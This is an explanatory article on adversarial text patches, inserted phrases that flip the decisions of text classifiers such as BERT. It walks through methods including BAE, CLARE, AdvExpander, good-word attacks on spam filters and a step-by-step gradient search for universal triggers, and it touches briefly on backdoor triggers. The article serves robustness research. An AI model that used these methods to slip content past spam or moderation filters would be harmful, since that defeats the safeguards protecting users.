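# Adversarial text patches: generated insertions that change a text classifier's decision

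## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and the original image patch

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into a fixed set of categories. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, news stories by topic, or pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first (entailment). An adversarial text patch is a span of text that an attacker adds to a document to make a classifier mislabel it. The original document, called the host text, is otherwise unchanged. The classifier that the attacker wants to fool is the target classifier.

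The term "adversarial patch" comes from computer vision. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a printable sticker that makes image classifiers label a banana as a toaster when the sticker is next to it. Roa, Mahbub and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to film reviews in *Semantic Stealth*, using a language model to write added text meant to blend in with the review.

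### From tokens to probabilities

Before a classifier can do anything with a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns these into numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, work through a simple case by hand. They take a short, mixed film review and reduce it to six numbers, or features: 3 positive words, 2 negative words, a 1 because the word "no" occurs, 3 first- and second-person pronouns, a 0 because there is no exclamation mark, and the logarithm of the length (66 words and punctuation marks, so 4.19). Each feature has a weight, which a real classifier learns from labelled examples. The classifier multiplies, adds up, and adds a constant of 0.1:

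$$z = 2.5\cdot 3 - 5.0\cdot 2 - 1.2\cdot 1 + 0.5\cdot 3 + 2.0\cdot 0 + 0.7\cdot 4.19 + 0.1 = 0.833$$

The sum $z$ is the logit. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps it to a number between 0 and 1, here 0.70. The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 and "negative" 0.30. Since 0.70 is above one half, it outputs "positive".

With more than two classes there is one logit per class, and the softmax function turns the whole list into probabilities that add up to 1:

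$$\text{softmax}(z_i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In the textbook's example, six classes have the logits 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1, and the class with the logit 3.2 has a probability of 0.74.

Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which learn their own features. A common choice is BERT. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calls it the most widely used bidirectional encoder. A bidirectional encoder is a network that represents each token using the words on both sides of it. The last step is nearly the same as in the hand-made example. For a two-class task, the network condenses the input into one vector, maps that vector to two numbers, applies softmax and outputs the more probable label (*BERT and Beyond*, university lecture).

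Training usually measures how wrong the classifier is on a text by cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If the review above is positive, the loss is $-\ln 0.70 = 0.36$. If it is negative, the loss is $-\ln 0.30 = 1.2$. The loss is zero when the correct label has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and an attacker changes the text to increase it without changing the weights.

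One added sentence can change the toy classifier's decision. Suppose the review is positive and someone appends "The weather that evening was terrible." This adds one negative word and makes the text seven items longer. With the same weights, $z$ falls from 0.833 to about −4.10, the probability of "positive" drops to 0.016, and the loss rises from 0.36 to 4.1. The classifier now labels the review negative with 98% confidence, although nothing in it about the film has changed. A neural network takes context into account, so this sentence would probably not change its decision, and the attacker has to search for one that does.

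### Adversarial examples and levels of access

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that is similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance, but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. NIST's history lists attacks in 2004 on the linear text classifiers in spam filters, nine years before the work that started the current wave of research on neural networks for images.

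In images the standard recipe uses the gradient, the list of slopes that gives, for each pixel, how the loss would respond to a small change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the simplest version:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $x$ the image and $y$ its correct label. Every pixel moves by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. One network in that work misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

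A person may be unable to tell such an image from the original. With text, any change is visible, as *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out in the documentation for TextAttack, an open-source library for running attacks on language classifiers. Researchers therefore use a looser standard of similarity. Some attacks make changes that look like typing errors, while others, known as word substitution, replace words with near-synonyms.

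Computing the gradient requires the weights, and an attacker may not have them. Three levels of access matter here:

- With full access, the attacker has the weights and can compute the gradient directly.
- With score access, the attacker can submit texts and gets back the predicted label and its confidence.
- With labels only, the attacker can submit texts and gets back the label and nothing else.

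An attacker who sees scores learns more from each query than one who sees only labels. If a change to a review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60, an attacker with score access can see that the change helped and build on it. An attacker with only labels gets "positive" both times and can't tell whether the change helped. Label-only attacks exist, but they have to search along the boundary between two labels. For attackers who can only submit inputs, NIST reports that recent methods typically need under 1,000 queries.

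The names for these levels are inconsistent. "White-box" usually means full access, but papers use "black-box" both for access to scores and for access to labels only. NIST classes both as black-box attacks, calling them "score-based" and "decision-based". Roa and colleagues reserve "black-box" for labels only and call score access "grey-box", though they note that earlier attacks with the same access are called "black-box" in the literature. NIST also has a "gray-box" category, but uses it for partial knowledge of the model, such as knowing its architecture but not its parameters. Brown and colleagues' "blackbox" attack makes no queries to its target, since they create the patch using four models and test it on a fifth. A reader comparing two "black-box" results therefore has to check what each attacker could observe.

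### Attack success rate and accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts whose predicted label changes after the attack. It excludes texts that the classifier already gets wrong because the attack has no correct prediction to change.

TextAttack gives an example with 200 film reviews and an attack that edits characters. The classifier labelled 157 of the 200 correctly before the attack, a clean accuracy of 78.5%. The attack succeeded on 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 reviews still correctly classified, or 14.5% of the 200. The three percentages fit together:

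$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

In numbers, 0.785 × (1 − 0.815) = 0.145.

The conversion only works when the success rate is a share of the correctly classified texts. If someone reported the same 128 successes as a share of all 200 reviews, the rate would be 64%, and the formula would give an accuracy of 28%, almost twice the true figure. Accuracy under attack would then have to be calculated as 78.5% minus 64%, which is 14.5%. The formula also requires that texts the classifier got wrong at the start stay wrong. This holds in TextAttack's procedure, which skips those texts, but it can fail when someone adds the same phrase to every text in a dataset, because the phrase may correct a few of the wrong answers.

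An attack's success rate does not measure how accurate the classifier was before the attack. The sentiment classifier that Roa and colleagues attacked correctly classified 23,966 of 25,000 reviews, about 96%. A 50% success rate on that set would reduce its accuracy to 48%. The same success rate would reduce the accuracy of TextAttack's weaker classifier to 39%.

### Perplexity

Studies of text patches also report how natural the added text is, and the usual stand-in for naturalness is perplexity. It measures how improbable a language model finds a text, per word or per token. *N-gram Language Models*, another chapter of the Jurafsky and Martin textbook, defines it for a text of $N$ words as

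$$\text{perplexity}(w_1 \dots w_N) = P(w_1 \dots w_N)^{-1/N}$$

The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. For the sentence "The film was dull", a language model might give "The" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, "film" 0.05 after "The", "was" 0.5 after "The film", and "dull" 0.02 after "The film was". The product is 0.0001. Its inverse is 10,000, and the perplexity is the fourth root of that, which is 10. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely words at each step.

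If "toaster" replaces "dull" and the model gives it a probability of 0.000002, the perplexity of the sentence jumps to 100. One odd word can have this effect in a four-word sentence but would barely change the perplexity of a two-hundred-word review, so it matters whether a study computes perplexity on the patch alone or on the whole document. Perplexity also depends on the language model used. The textbook reports values of 962, 170 and 109 for the same newspaper text under three simple models. Two perplexities are comparable only if the models used to compute them share a vocabulary.

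Low perplexity means predictable text, which is what an attacker wants if a filter discards improbable inputs.

### The image patch of 2017

Most earlier attacks on image classifiers spread a faint change over the whole picture, and the attacker had to compute it for that picture. Brown and colleagues instead used a patch that completely replaces a small region of the image, and its pixels can take any value, so the change need not be faint. They also set a harder goal, which was to make one patch work on any photograph and in any position.

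They found it by searching for the patch $p$ that makes the following average as high as possible:

$$\text{score}(p) = \underset{x,\,t,\,l}{\text{average}}\,\big[\ln P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

The operator $A$ applies a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size, to the patch $p$ and pastes the result onto the photograph $x$ at location $l$. The attacker chooses the class $\hat{y}$, for example "toaster". Each training step draws random photographs, transformations and locations, pastes in the patch, computes the probability of "toaster", and adjusts the patch's pixels along the gradient to increase that probability. Because the photographs and locations keep changing, the patch can't depend on any particular background.

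The quantity inside the brackets is the negative of the cross-entropy loss for the class "toaster", so this attack is targeted: it lowers the loss on a chosen wrong label. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct label and accepts any wrong label. Targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent for a classifier with only two labels, such as positive and negative.

In the best-known demonstration, the VGG16 network classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed sticker was also on the table, it classified the photograph as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The more systematic tests digitally pasted the patch at random places on 400 randomly chosen images for each patch size. They compared patches made with full access to the models under test, patches tested on a model not used to make them, and a plain picture of a toaster.

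The comparison with a picture of a toaster is the most instructive. A classifier that outputs "toaster" for an image containing a toaster has arguably made no mistake, so a patch that worked no better than a photograph of one would be of little interest. The optimised patches worked far better. A later benchmark, *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), makes a similar comparison with random patches. The equivalent for text is a control insertion, which is added text that nobody has optimised against the classifier. A text patch's success rate is hard to interpret without one.

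A patch that has to work on every image, at every position and for a chosen class must be much larger than a change tailored to one image. The printed patch had some effect on a commercial phone app that the researchers had not trained it against, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

Brown and colleagues believe the patch works because it is more salient than any real object. A photograph may show several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so in their view the network learns to pick out the most salient one. They do not test this interpretation separately.

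### What carries over to text

Like an image patch, a text patch is local and separable. It has a clear beginning and end, and deleting it restores the original document. A text classifier may also give a single label to an input with mixed content, such as a review that praises the acting but complains about the plot. However, the choice of position is the only transformation in the image attack with an obvious counterpart in text, since rotation, for example, doesn't apply to a sentence.

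The search is harder for text because tokens are discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by an arbitrarily small amount. Neural networks represent tokens as points in a continuous space, and an attacker with full access to the model can compute which direction in that space raises the loss. But most points in the space correspond to no token, and Roa and colleagues note that the nearest real token may not lie in the direction of the gradient. A small step in the space can also change the meaning a lot. Unconstrained searches often produce strings that make no sense.

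A sticker also hides part of the image, whereas a text patch only adds words and leaves all the evidence for the original label in the document. The added words must fit within the classifier's length limit. The classifier in *Semantic Stealth* accepts at most 512 tokens, so the researchers used only reviews that would still fit with the longest patch attached, which was 50 tokens for that dataset.

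The last difference is that people can read the patch. Brown and colleagues suggest that someone who notices their sticker may take it for a piece of art, but the sticker doesn't change the fact that the image shows a banana. Added words have a meaning, which can affect which label is correct. The sentence about the weather leaves a positive review positive. If the added sentence had been "I regretted buying a ticket", the toy classifier might also have switched to "negative", but many readers would have agreed with it.

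## What a text patch is and how it differs from changing single words

A text patch leaves every word of the host text in place, which separates it from most other attacks on text classifiers. A little notation makes the definition exact. The host text is a sequence of $n$ tokens, $x = x_1 \dots x_n$, and the patch is a sequence of $m$ tokens, $p = p_1 \dots p_m$. The attacker picks a position $i$ between 0 and $n$ and inserts the patch there:

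$$x \oplus_i p = x_1 \dots x_i \; p_1 \dots p_m \; x_{i+1} \dots x_n$$

Position 0 puts the patch before the host text and position $n$ puts it after. In the toy example about the weather, the review has $n = 66$ words and punctuation marks, the patch has $m = 7$, and the patch's position is $i = 66$.

Suppose the classifier $f$ labels the host correctly, so $f(x) = y$. The patch succeeds if it meets three conditions:

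- It is no longer than an agreed limit: $m \le L$.
- The classifier's label changes: $f(x \oplus_i p) \neq y$.
- The correct label does not change, so $y$ is still right for the text with the patch in it. This is label preservation.

A program can check the first two conditions, but the third takes human judgement. The formula already guarantees that the host stays intact.

How strict the limit $L$ is depends on the length of the host. Roa and colleagues allowed 50 tokens on film reviews, but a patch that size would be much longer than an eight-word question.

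### Borderline cases

The smallest possible patch is a single word. In *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of turning "I recommend" into "I highly recommend". Their formula for insertion is the one above with $m = 1$. In practice, their attack, CLARE, often inserts several single words in different places. Deleting all of them would still restore the host, so these insertions are closely related to text patches, but they don't form a single span.

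Adding even one word can change the meaning of the host text. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a character says a magic word "but nothing happened". The attack changes this to "but nothing unexpected happened". Every original word is still there, but the new sentence could mean that the spell worked.

The definition does not require a patch to be true, so an invented fact also counts. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) took an encyclopedia entry about the Lionceau, a light aircraft, and added that it "has appeared in an American romantic movie directed by Cameron Crowe". The classifier labelled the original entry as a means of transportation with 99.9% confidence and the altered entry as a film with 90.2% confidence.

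A comment under someone else's article is a patch only if the classifier reads the article and its comments as one text. In that case, the article is the host $x$, and the commenter controls only the patch $p$. If the site classifies each comment separately, the comment is the whole input and has no host.

Rewriting does not count as a text patch because it can remove original words. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite whole claims while keeping their meaning, so no particular word of the original has to remain. *R&R* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2021) replaces three consecutive words at a time with two, three or four new ones, which can lengthen the text but still removes original words.

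A text patch also requires that the attacker has not altered the classifier $f$, which excludes backdoor triggers. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the classifier learns to output a chosen label whenever a certain phrase occurs. Adding that phrase to a document later looks exactly like inserting a patch, but the attacker chose the phrase $p$ first and changed $f$ to respond to it. An attacker with a text patch searches for a $p$ that works on the existing $f$.

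### How word substitution works

A typical substitution attack with score access first deletes each word of the host in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct label drops. Then, starting with the words whose deletion caused the largest drops, it tries near-synonyms for each word and keeps the one that lowers the probability most, until the label changes.

The standard baseline is TextFooler. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and claimed that it preserves meaning, grammar and the label that people would give. It doesn't always do so. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) show in *BAE* that it turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises".

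Researchers still study word substitution. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm called GAversary, which keeps a population of candidate attacks, each a list of word positions and their replacements. In each round, it combines pairs of candidates, favouring those that bring the classifier closer to a wrong label, and adds a new replacement to each combination. It chooses this replacement by hiding the original word and looking for words that fit the four words on either side.

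On short film reviews, GAversary reduced the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 84.2% to 19.5%, a success rate of about 77%. Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, left the classifier at 36.5%, and A2T, a synonym attack from 2021, left it at 59.8%. GAversary also replaced more of the words, 20.7% against 13.7% for BAE and 12.0% for A2T. On news articles, it only reduced accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2%. The targets were BERT and two smaller networks, the same kinds of classifier that Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked in 2020, so the results don't show how newer models respond.

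*Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (Waghela, Sen and colleagues, 2025) describes changes at the sentence, paragraph and document level, and lists paraphrasing among its techniques. The implementation, however, is word substitution. It uses gradients to find the most influential words and replaces them with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, so it requires full access to the model that supplies the gradients. In the reported results, a BERT classifier's accuracy on news articles falls from 94.2% to 6.7% when the attack changes 8.6% of the words. The paper prints no attacked texts, so readers can't judge whether those changes kept the meaning.

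### What the attacker must control

An attacker can add a patch without permission to edit the host's existing words, which substitution requires. Someone who can only append a sentence to a shared document, or post below an article that the classifier reads together with its comments, can attempt a patch but not a substitution.

An attacker who wrote the host text can change its words or insert a patch, but may still want to keep the original wording. Liang and colleagues give the example of a spam message, which has to get past the filter and still deliver its advertisement. The spammer can add a sentence and leave the advertisement complete, rather than risk damaging it by replacing words.

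### The size of the search space

Take a review of 20 words and suppose that each word has five acceptable near-synonyms. Counting "no change", there are six options per word, so the number of variants is

$$6^{20} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}$$

No substitution attack on this review can go beyond that number, because the host has only 20 words to replace.

A patch can go in any of 21 positions. The number of words that could fill each slot depends on how strict the attacker is. Li and colleagues started from a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens and discarded those that a language model found too improbable in context or that changed the sentence too much, which left 42 candidates on average. With 42 as a rough figure for each slot, the numbers of three-word and ten-word patches are

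$$21 \times 42^{3} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{6} \qquad\qquad 21 \times 42^{10} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{17}$$

There are far fewer possible three-word patches than synonym variants of the host text. Possible ten-word patches outnumber those variants by about a hundred to one, and each additional word multiplies the number of patches by 42. The patch's advantage therefore comes from its length and from the freedom to use words that are not synonyms of any word in the host text.

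Neither kind of attack tries every option. A substitution attack can test the 100 single replacements separately and combine the best ones, which works well. A sentence is harder to build this way because its first few words may have no effect on the classifier until the rest are there. Xu and colleagues point out that attacks choosing each change for its immediate effect miss changes that only work in combination. An insertion attack can avoid this problem by adding only single words, or by using a program to write whole phrases and testing each phrase as a unit.

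### What stands in for a small change

The usual measure of a substitution's size is the percentage of words changed. Singh and colleagues calculate it from the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. This doesn't work for insertion. If someone changes "the film was dull" to "frankly the film was dull", every original word moves one place to the right, so no position has the same word in both texts. An attacker who inserts words has to count the added words instead.

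Substitution attacks also try to limit the change in meaning. They may require the replacement to come from a list of synonyms or to be the same part of speech as the original. These rules compare a new word with the one it replaces, so they don't apply to an inserted word, which replaces nothing. Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, for example, requires a replacement to match the part of speech of the old word but drops this requirement for insertions.

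Another safeguard is a minimum sentence similarity. A neural network, often the Universal Sentence Encoder, converts the original and altered texts into lists of numbers. The attack compares these using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and rejects any change that brings the score below a threshold. This suits word substitution because a good synonym should preserve the sentence's meaning, so a drop in similarity suggests a bad substitution. Xu and colleagues state the underlying assumption that high similarity implies the label is preserved.

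An added sentence is supposed to add something, and the host around it keeps the score high whatever it adds. A crude version of the measure shows why. Represent each text by its word counts, and suppose that no word occurs twice. Adding $m$ new words to a host of $n$ words gives a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{n+m}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+m}}$$

With a 20-word host and a five-word patch, the similarity is 0.89 whether the patch is "I regretted buying a ticket" or "We saw it on Tuesday", although only the first gives an opinion. Replacing two of the host's 20 words instead would give 0.90. Under this measure, a threshold of 0.8 is in effect a length limit of 11 words for a patch on a 20-word review and 112 words on a 200-word review.

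Sentence encoders capture meaning better than word counts do, but Garg and Ramakrishnan found the same tendency in the Universal Sentence Encoder. On every dataset and classifier, their attack scored higher on similarity when it inserted words than when it replaced them, which they attribute to insertion keeping all the original words in order. They also compared an attack that replaces a word and then inserts another next to it with one that only replaces. The combined attack always had the higher similarity score, but on three datasets, annotators identified the original sentiment in 79% to 84% of its texts, compared with about 85% for replacement alone. They also rated the combined attack's texts as less natural. Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude that the similarity score is a poor guide to whether a text keeps its meaning.

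The choice of threshold also affects reported success rates. Li and colleagues required a similarity of 0.7 and reported that CLARE succeeded on 65.3% of news articles against a BERT classifier. When Xu and colleagues ran it on the same dataset and required 0.95, it succeeded on 28.8%. TextFooler's success rate fell from 56.1% to 16.8% between the same two studies. The studies trained their classifiers separately, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

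### How each kind of attack goes wrong

A bad word substitution can change a text's meaning or break its grammar. In the examples that Singh and colleagues print, BAE turns "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" of filmmaking into a "short" one, A2T moves a Senate vote from Wednesday to Thursday, and GAversary describes tears cascading "over per screen". An attack may also find no substitute for a word. TextFooler and PWWS, another synonym attack, could not replace "cybersecurity" in one of Li and colleagues' news articles because the word was missing from the attacks' vocabularies.

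A patch can't overwrite a fact in the host text, but it can contradict one. It can also be irrelevant or ungrammatical in context, or supply real evidence for the wrong label. Liang and colleagues changed a classifier's label for a positive review to negative by inserting "boring" into a complaint about last summer's blockbusters, which arguably doesn't change the opinion of the reviewed film. They changed the label for a negative review of a music player to positive by inserting a clause about people "who might think the design is awesome and amazing", which a reader could reasonably count as praise.

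### Phrases inserted by hand

Early work on these methods mostly went toward automating them. Liang and colleagues wrote their insertions by hand, using the classifier to decide which words to include and where to put them. Their main target was a network that reads text character by character and sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes.

With full access to the classifier, they calculated gradients for all the training texts and collected the phrases that most often strongly influenced each class. The top phrases for buildings included "historic", "church" and "located". The same calculation on a single host text showed which phrases supported its current label, and therefore where to intervene. With access only to the classifier's scores, they instead blanked out one word at a time and recorded the change in confidence. In an entry on a television series, blanking out "television" lowered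 the classifier's confidence by 42 percentage points. The two methods agreed on about 80% of the influential phrases.

Sometimes one word was enough to change the classifier's answer. Adding "historic" to an entry on the Uganda Securities Exchange changed it from "company" with 99.7% confidence to "building" with 88.6%. When an attack needed several influential phrases, the researchers looked for a true fact that contained them. In an entry on a pop record, they described the record label as "an entertainment company founded in 1996 in Seoul, South Korea", which changed the answer from "album" to "company". If they couldn't find a suitable fact, they invented one that an internet search would not disprove.

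Their main experiment consists of 26 successful attacks with no count of failed attempts, so its success rate is unknown. Only six attacks used insertion alone. The other 20 misspelled or removed words, with or without insertions. Each attacked text took about 15 minutes to write.

Liang and colleagues also gave 23 students 20 texts each, half of them attacked. The students classified 94.2% of the originals and 94.8% of the attacked texts correctly. They marked 240 places as suspicious, but only 12 were among the 594 actual changes. This is good evidence that careful edits by hand can go unnoticed, but the study doesn't report insertions separately from misspellings and removals.

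### Single words chosen by a language model

By 2020, researchers were using masked language models, which are trained to fill in blanks, to choose words. BAE inserts a blank to the left or right of an important word and uses BERT to generate the 50 most probable fillers. It discards function words and fillers that lower sentence similarity below 0.8, and on sentiment tasks it also discards antonyms. If several remaining words change the classifier's label, it picks the one with the highest similarity. If none do, it keeps the word that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves to the next position.

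Garg and Ramakrishnan ran versions that only replaced words and versions that only inserted them. Against a BERT classifier, insertion reduced accuracy further on all seven datasets:

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before (%) | Replace only (%) | Insert only (%) | Similarity, replace | Similarity, insert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (sentiment) | 10.3 | 96.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
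| Yelp (sentiment) | 11.7 | 95.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 17.6 | 85.0 | 46.0 | 31.0 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| MR (sentiment) | 20.0 | 85.3 | 44.1 | 32.1 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| MPQA (opinion) | 3.2 | 90.7 | 43.9 | 33.5 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Subj (subjectivity) | 23.5 | 97.0 | 77.2 | 74.6 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| TREC (question type) | 7.6 | 97.6 | 37.2 | 32.2 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The advantage is less consistent against two older types of network, where replacing words was sometimes the stronger attack. Three of the test sets, Amazon, Yelp and IMDB, contain only 100 sentences each. The texts are very short, so a few added words make up a large share of the input. In one example, three words are added to the seven-word sentence about delights and surprises, making it "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". The classifier's decision changed to negative, even though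 two of the added words, "lovely" and "pleasant", are compliments.

Replacing words and inserting words work on partly different texts. For 24.3% of the sentences in the MR film reviews, replacement alone failed, but an attack that could choose between replacing and inserting at each word succeeded. In another comparison on the same reviews, insertion alone failed but the mixed attack succeeded for 12.9% of the sentences.

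Li and colleagues compared the operations on longer texts, a sample of 1,000 news articles. Their attack, CLARE, uses a different language model, RoBERTa, and can also merge two words into one. With insertion alone, it succeeded on 59.4% of the articles while changing 6.9% of the words, or about three words in an average article. Replacement alone succeeded on 58.8%, and all three operations together on 65.3%. The insert-only texts had a perplexity of 95, compared with 63 for the original articles and 331 for TextFooler's output. Removing the requirement that each new word be plausible according to the language model raised the full attack's success rate to 89.5%, but more than doubled perplexity.

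### Whole modifiers, and classifiers certified against substitution

BAE and CLARE insert single words at scattered points in the host. *AdvExpander* (2020) comes closer to a text patch because it automatically inserts whole phrases and clauses. It parses the host and uses grammatical rules to find places that can take a modifier, such as a prepositional phrase after "most people". A neural network trained on a large general corpus then writes candidate modifiers for those places. The attack uses the target classifier's scores to steer the network towards modifiers that lower the probability of the correct label. If several finished texts change the classifier's decision, the attack returns the one with the lowest perplexity.

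The attack makes up to three insertions in a short text and up to five in a film review. Some tasks compare two sentences, for example to decide whether one follows from the other. When the correct answer is that they match, the attack only expands phrases that both sentences share, and it adds the same modifier to both. For example, "the girl" might become "the girl in the park" in both sentences. This is meant to ensure that they still match.

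*AdvExpander* reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.7% to 27.2% on an entailment task and from 92.0% to 16.4% on 1,000 film reviews. The attack increased the reviews' average length from 257 to 291 words. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because the classifier correctly labelled 87.9% of the original reviews longer than 291 words. Measuring the effect of an arbitrary modifier would still require a control insertion. Randomly generated modifiers reportedly work well too, so part of the effect may come from trying many fluent phrases until one succeeds.

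People coped much better with the expanded texts. The majority vote of three annotators matched the correct label for 84.5% of the attacked film reviews and 88.0% of the originals. When the task was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, agreement with the correct label was 85.0% for the originals, 80.0% for the expanded texts and 71.5% for TextFooler's versions.

The most informative test used classifiers trained to have certified robustness against word substitution, meaning a proof that no replacement from a stated set can change the label. The film-review results compare one of these with two ordinary classifiers:

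| Classifier | Accuracy before (%) | Under TextFooler (%) | Under AdvExpander (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 90.0 | 0.4 | 10.9 |
| BERT | 92.0 | 14.3 | 16.4 |
| Network certified against substitution | 79.3 | 10.0 | 6.6 |

The certified network was more robust to TextFooler than the ordinary convolutional network, but less robust to insertion. It was also less accurate before any attack, which makes the gap in accuracy under insertion look larger than it is. AdvExpander's success rate was about 92% against the certified network and 88% against the ordinary one. The two networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the certificate. Still, the result is expected, because a certificate against substitution only covers changes that keep the number of words the same, and a patch adds words.

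Similarly, ordinary training on attacked texts helped mainly against the attack that produced them. *AdvExpander* describes an entailment classifier retrained with 80,000 extra examples from TextFooler. Its accuracy rose from 2.9% to 8.0% under TextFooler, but only from 23.8% to 24.1% under AdvExpander. Training on 80,000 examples from AdvExpander instead raised accuracy to 30.0% under AdvExpander, but only to 3.1% under TextFooler.

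## Phrases that work on any input

A universal trigger is one fixed phrase that changes a classifier's decision on many hosts, whereas BAE, CLARE and *AdvExpander* generate new text for each host. Finding the phrase may take thousands of queries or full access to a model, but anyone can then paste it into a document without querying the classifier.

### Good words in spam

Spammers used universal phrases long before researchers attacked neural networks with them. In a good word attack, a spammer adds words typical of legitimate email to a spam message to get it past a filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words this takes.

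They attacked two kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which is another name for logistic regression. Like the toy review classifier, both add up weights, here one for each word, and they block the message if the sum is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.0 and a message contains "cheap" (1.5), "pills" (2.5), "order" (0.8) and "now" (0.2). It scores 5.0, so the filter blocks it. The spammer adds "meeting" (−0.9), "attached" (−1.2) and "regards" (−1.0):

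$$5.0 - 0.9 - 1.2 - 1.0 = 1.9$$

The message now gets through, and it still advertises pills. The same three words take 3.1 off the score of any message that doesn't already contain them, so they work on all such spam scoring up to 5.1. In a linear classifier, good words are universal because a word's weight doesn't depend on the text around it.

Lowd and Meek trained spam filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users and calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already adding them. Common English words worked, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that were frequent in news articles or newsgroups but rare in spam worked much better, with 112 enough for the naive Bayes filter and 149 for the maximum entropy filter.

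An attacker who can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks needs far fewer words. The attack starts with one spam message and one legitimate message and changes the legitimate one a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The versions before and after the last change differ by a single word, and the second is just barely blocked. The attacker then adds dictionary words to that version, one at a time, and any word that gets it through is a good word. After 3,000 to 4,300 queries, 59 words from the resulting list were enough against naive Bayes and 20 against maximum entropy. Ranking the good words by strength reduced this to 29 and 9, but required more than 60,000 queries.

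The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but it was easier to fool because it gave some words very large negative weights. Retraining on attacked messages brought both filters back to roughly their original performance, as long as the filter's owner could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. Lowd and Meek also considered detecting lists of unrelated words, but expected attackers to get around this by using a language model to write sentences containing those words.

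### How a gradient search finds a trigger

In a neural network the effect of a word depends on its context, so there is no guarantee that a universal phrase exists. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, showed that short ones often do. Their search looks for the phrase $p$ that gives the lowest average loss for a chosen wrong label $\hat{y}$ when it stands in front of the host texts $x$:

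$$\min_{p}\; \underset{x}{\text{average}}\,\big[-\ln P(\hat{y} \mid x \oplus_0 p)\big]$$

Brown and colleagues used this objective for the image patch, but with the opposite sign and with photographs instead of documents. To make the classifier label positive reviews as negative, an attacker averages over positive reviews and sets $\hat{y}$ to "negative".

The search requires full access to a classifier and works as follows:

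1. Choose a length and start with a filler phrase, such as "the the the".
2. Put the phrase in front of a batch of host texts and compute the gradient of the average loss for each word in the phrase.
3. Use the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if each word in the vocabulary took that position, and shortlist the best candidates.
4. Run the classifier with each shortlisted word in place and keep the one that gives the lowest actual loss.
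5. Go on to the next position, then repeat the whole process with new batches.

The estimate in step 3 adapts an earlier method called HotFlip. A word's embedding is the list of numbers that gives its position in the network's continuous space. If $e$ is the embedding of the current word, $e'$ that of a candidate and $g$ the gradient, the estimated change in loss is

$$(e' - e)\cdot g$$

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the current word is at (0.1, 0.2), and the gradient is (0.8, −0.5). A candidate at (−0.9, 0.6) differs from the current word by (−1.0, 0.4). The dot product of that difference with the gradient is −0.8 − 0.2 = −1.0, so the candidate should lower the loss by about 1. A candidate at (0.9, −0.4) gets an estimate of +0.94 and is rejected. Repeating this calculation for every word in the vocabulary takes less compute than running any of the classifiers once.

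The search scores only real words, however far they are from the current one, so it never lands on a point between words. Wallace and colleagues also tried taking small steps and then moving to the nearest word, but this converged more slowly.

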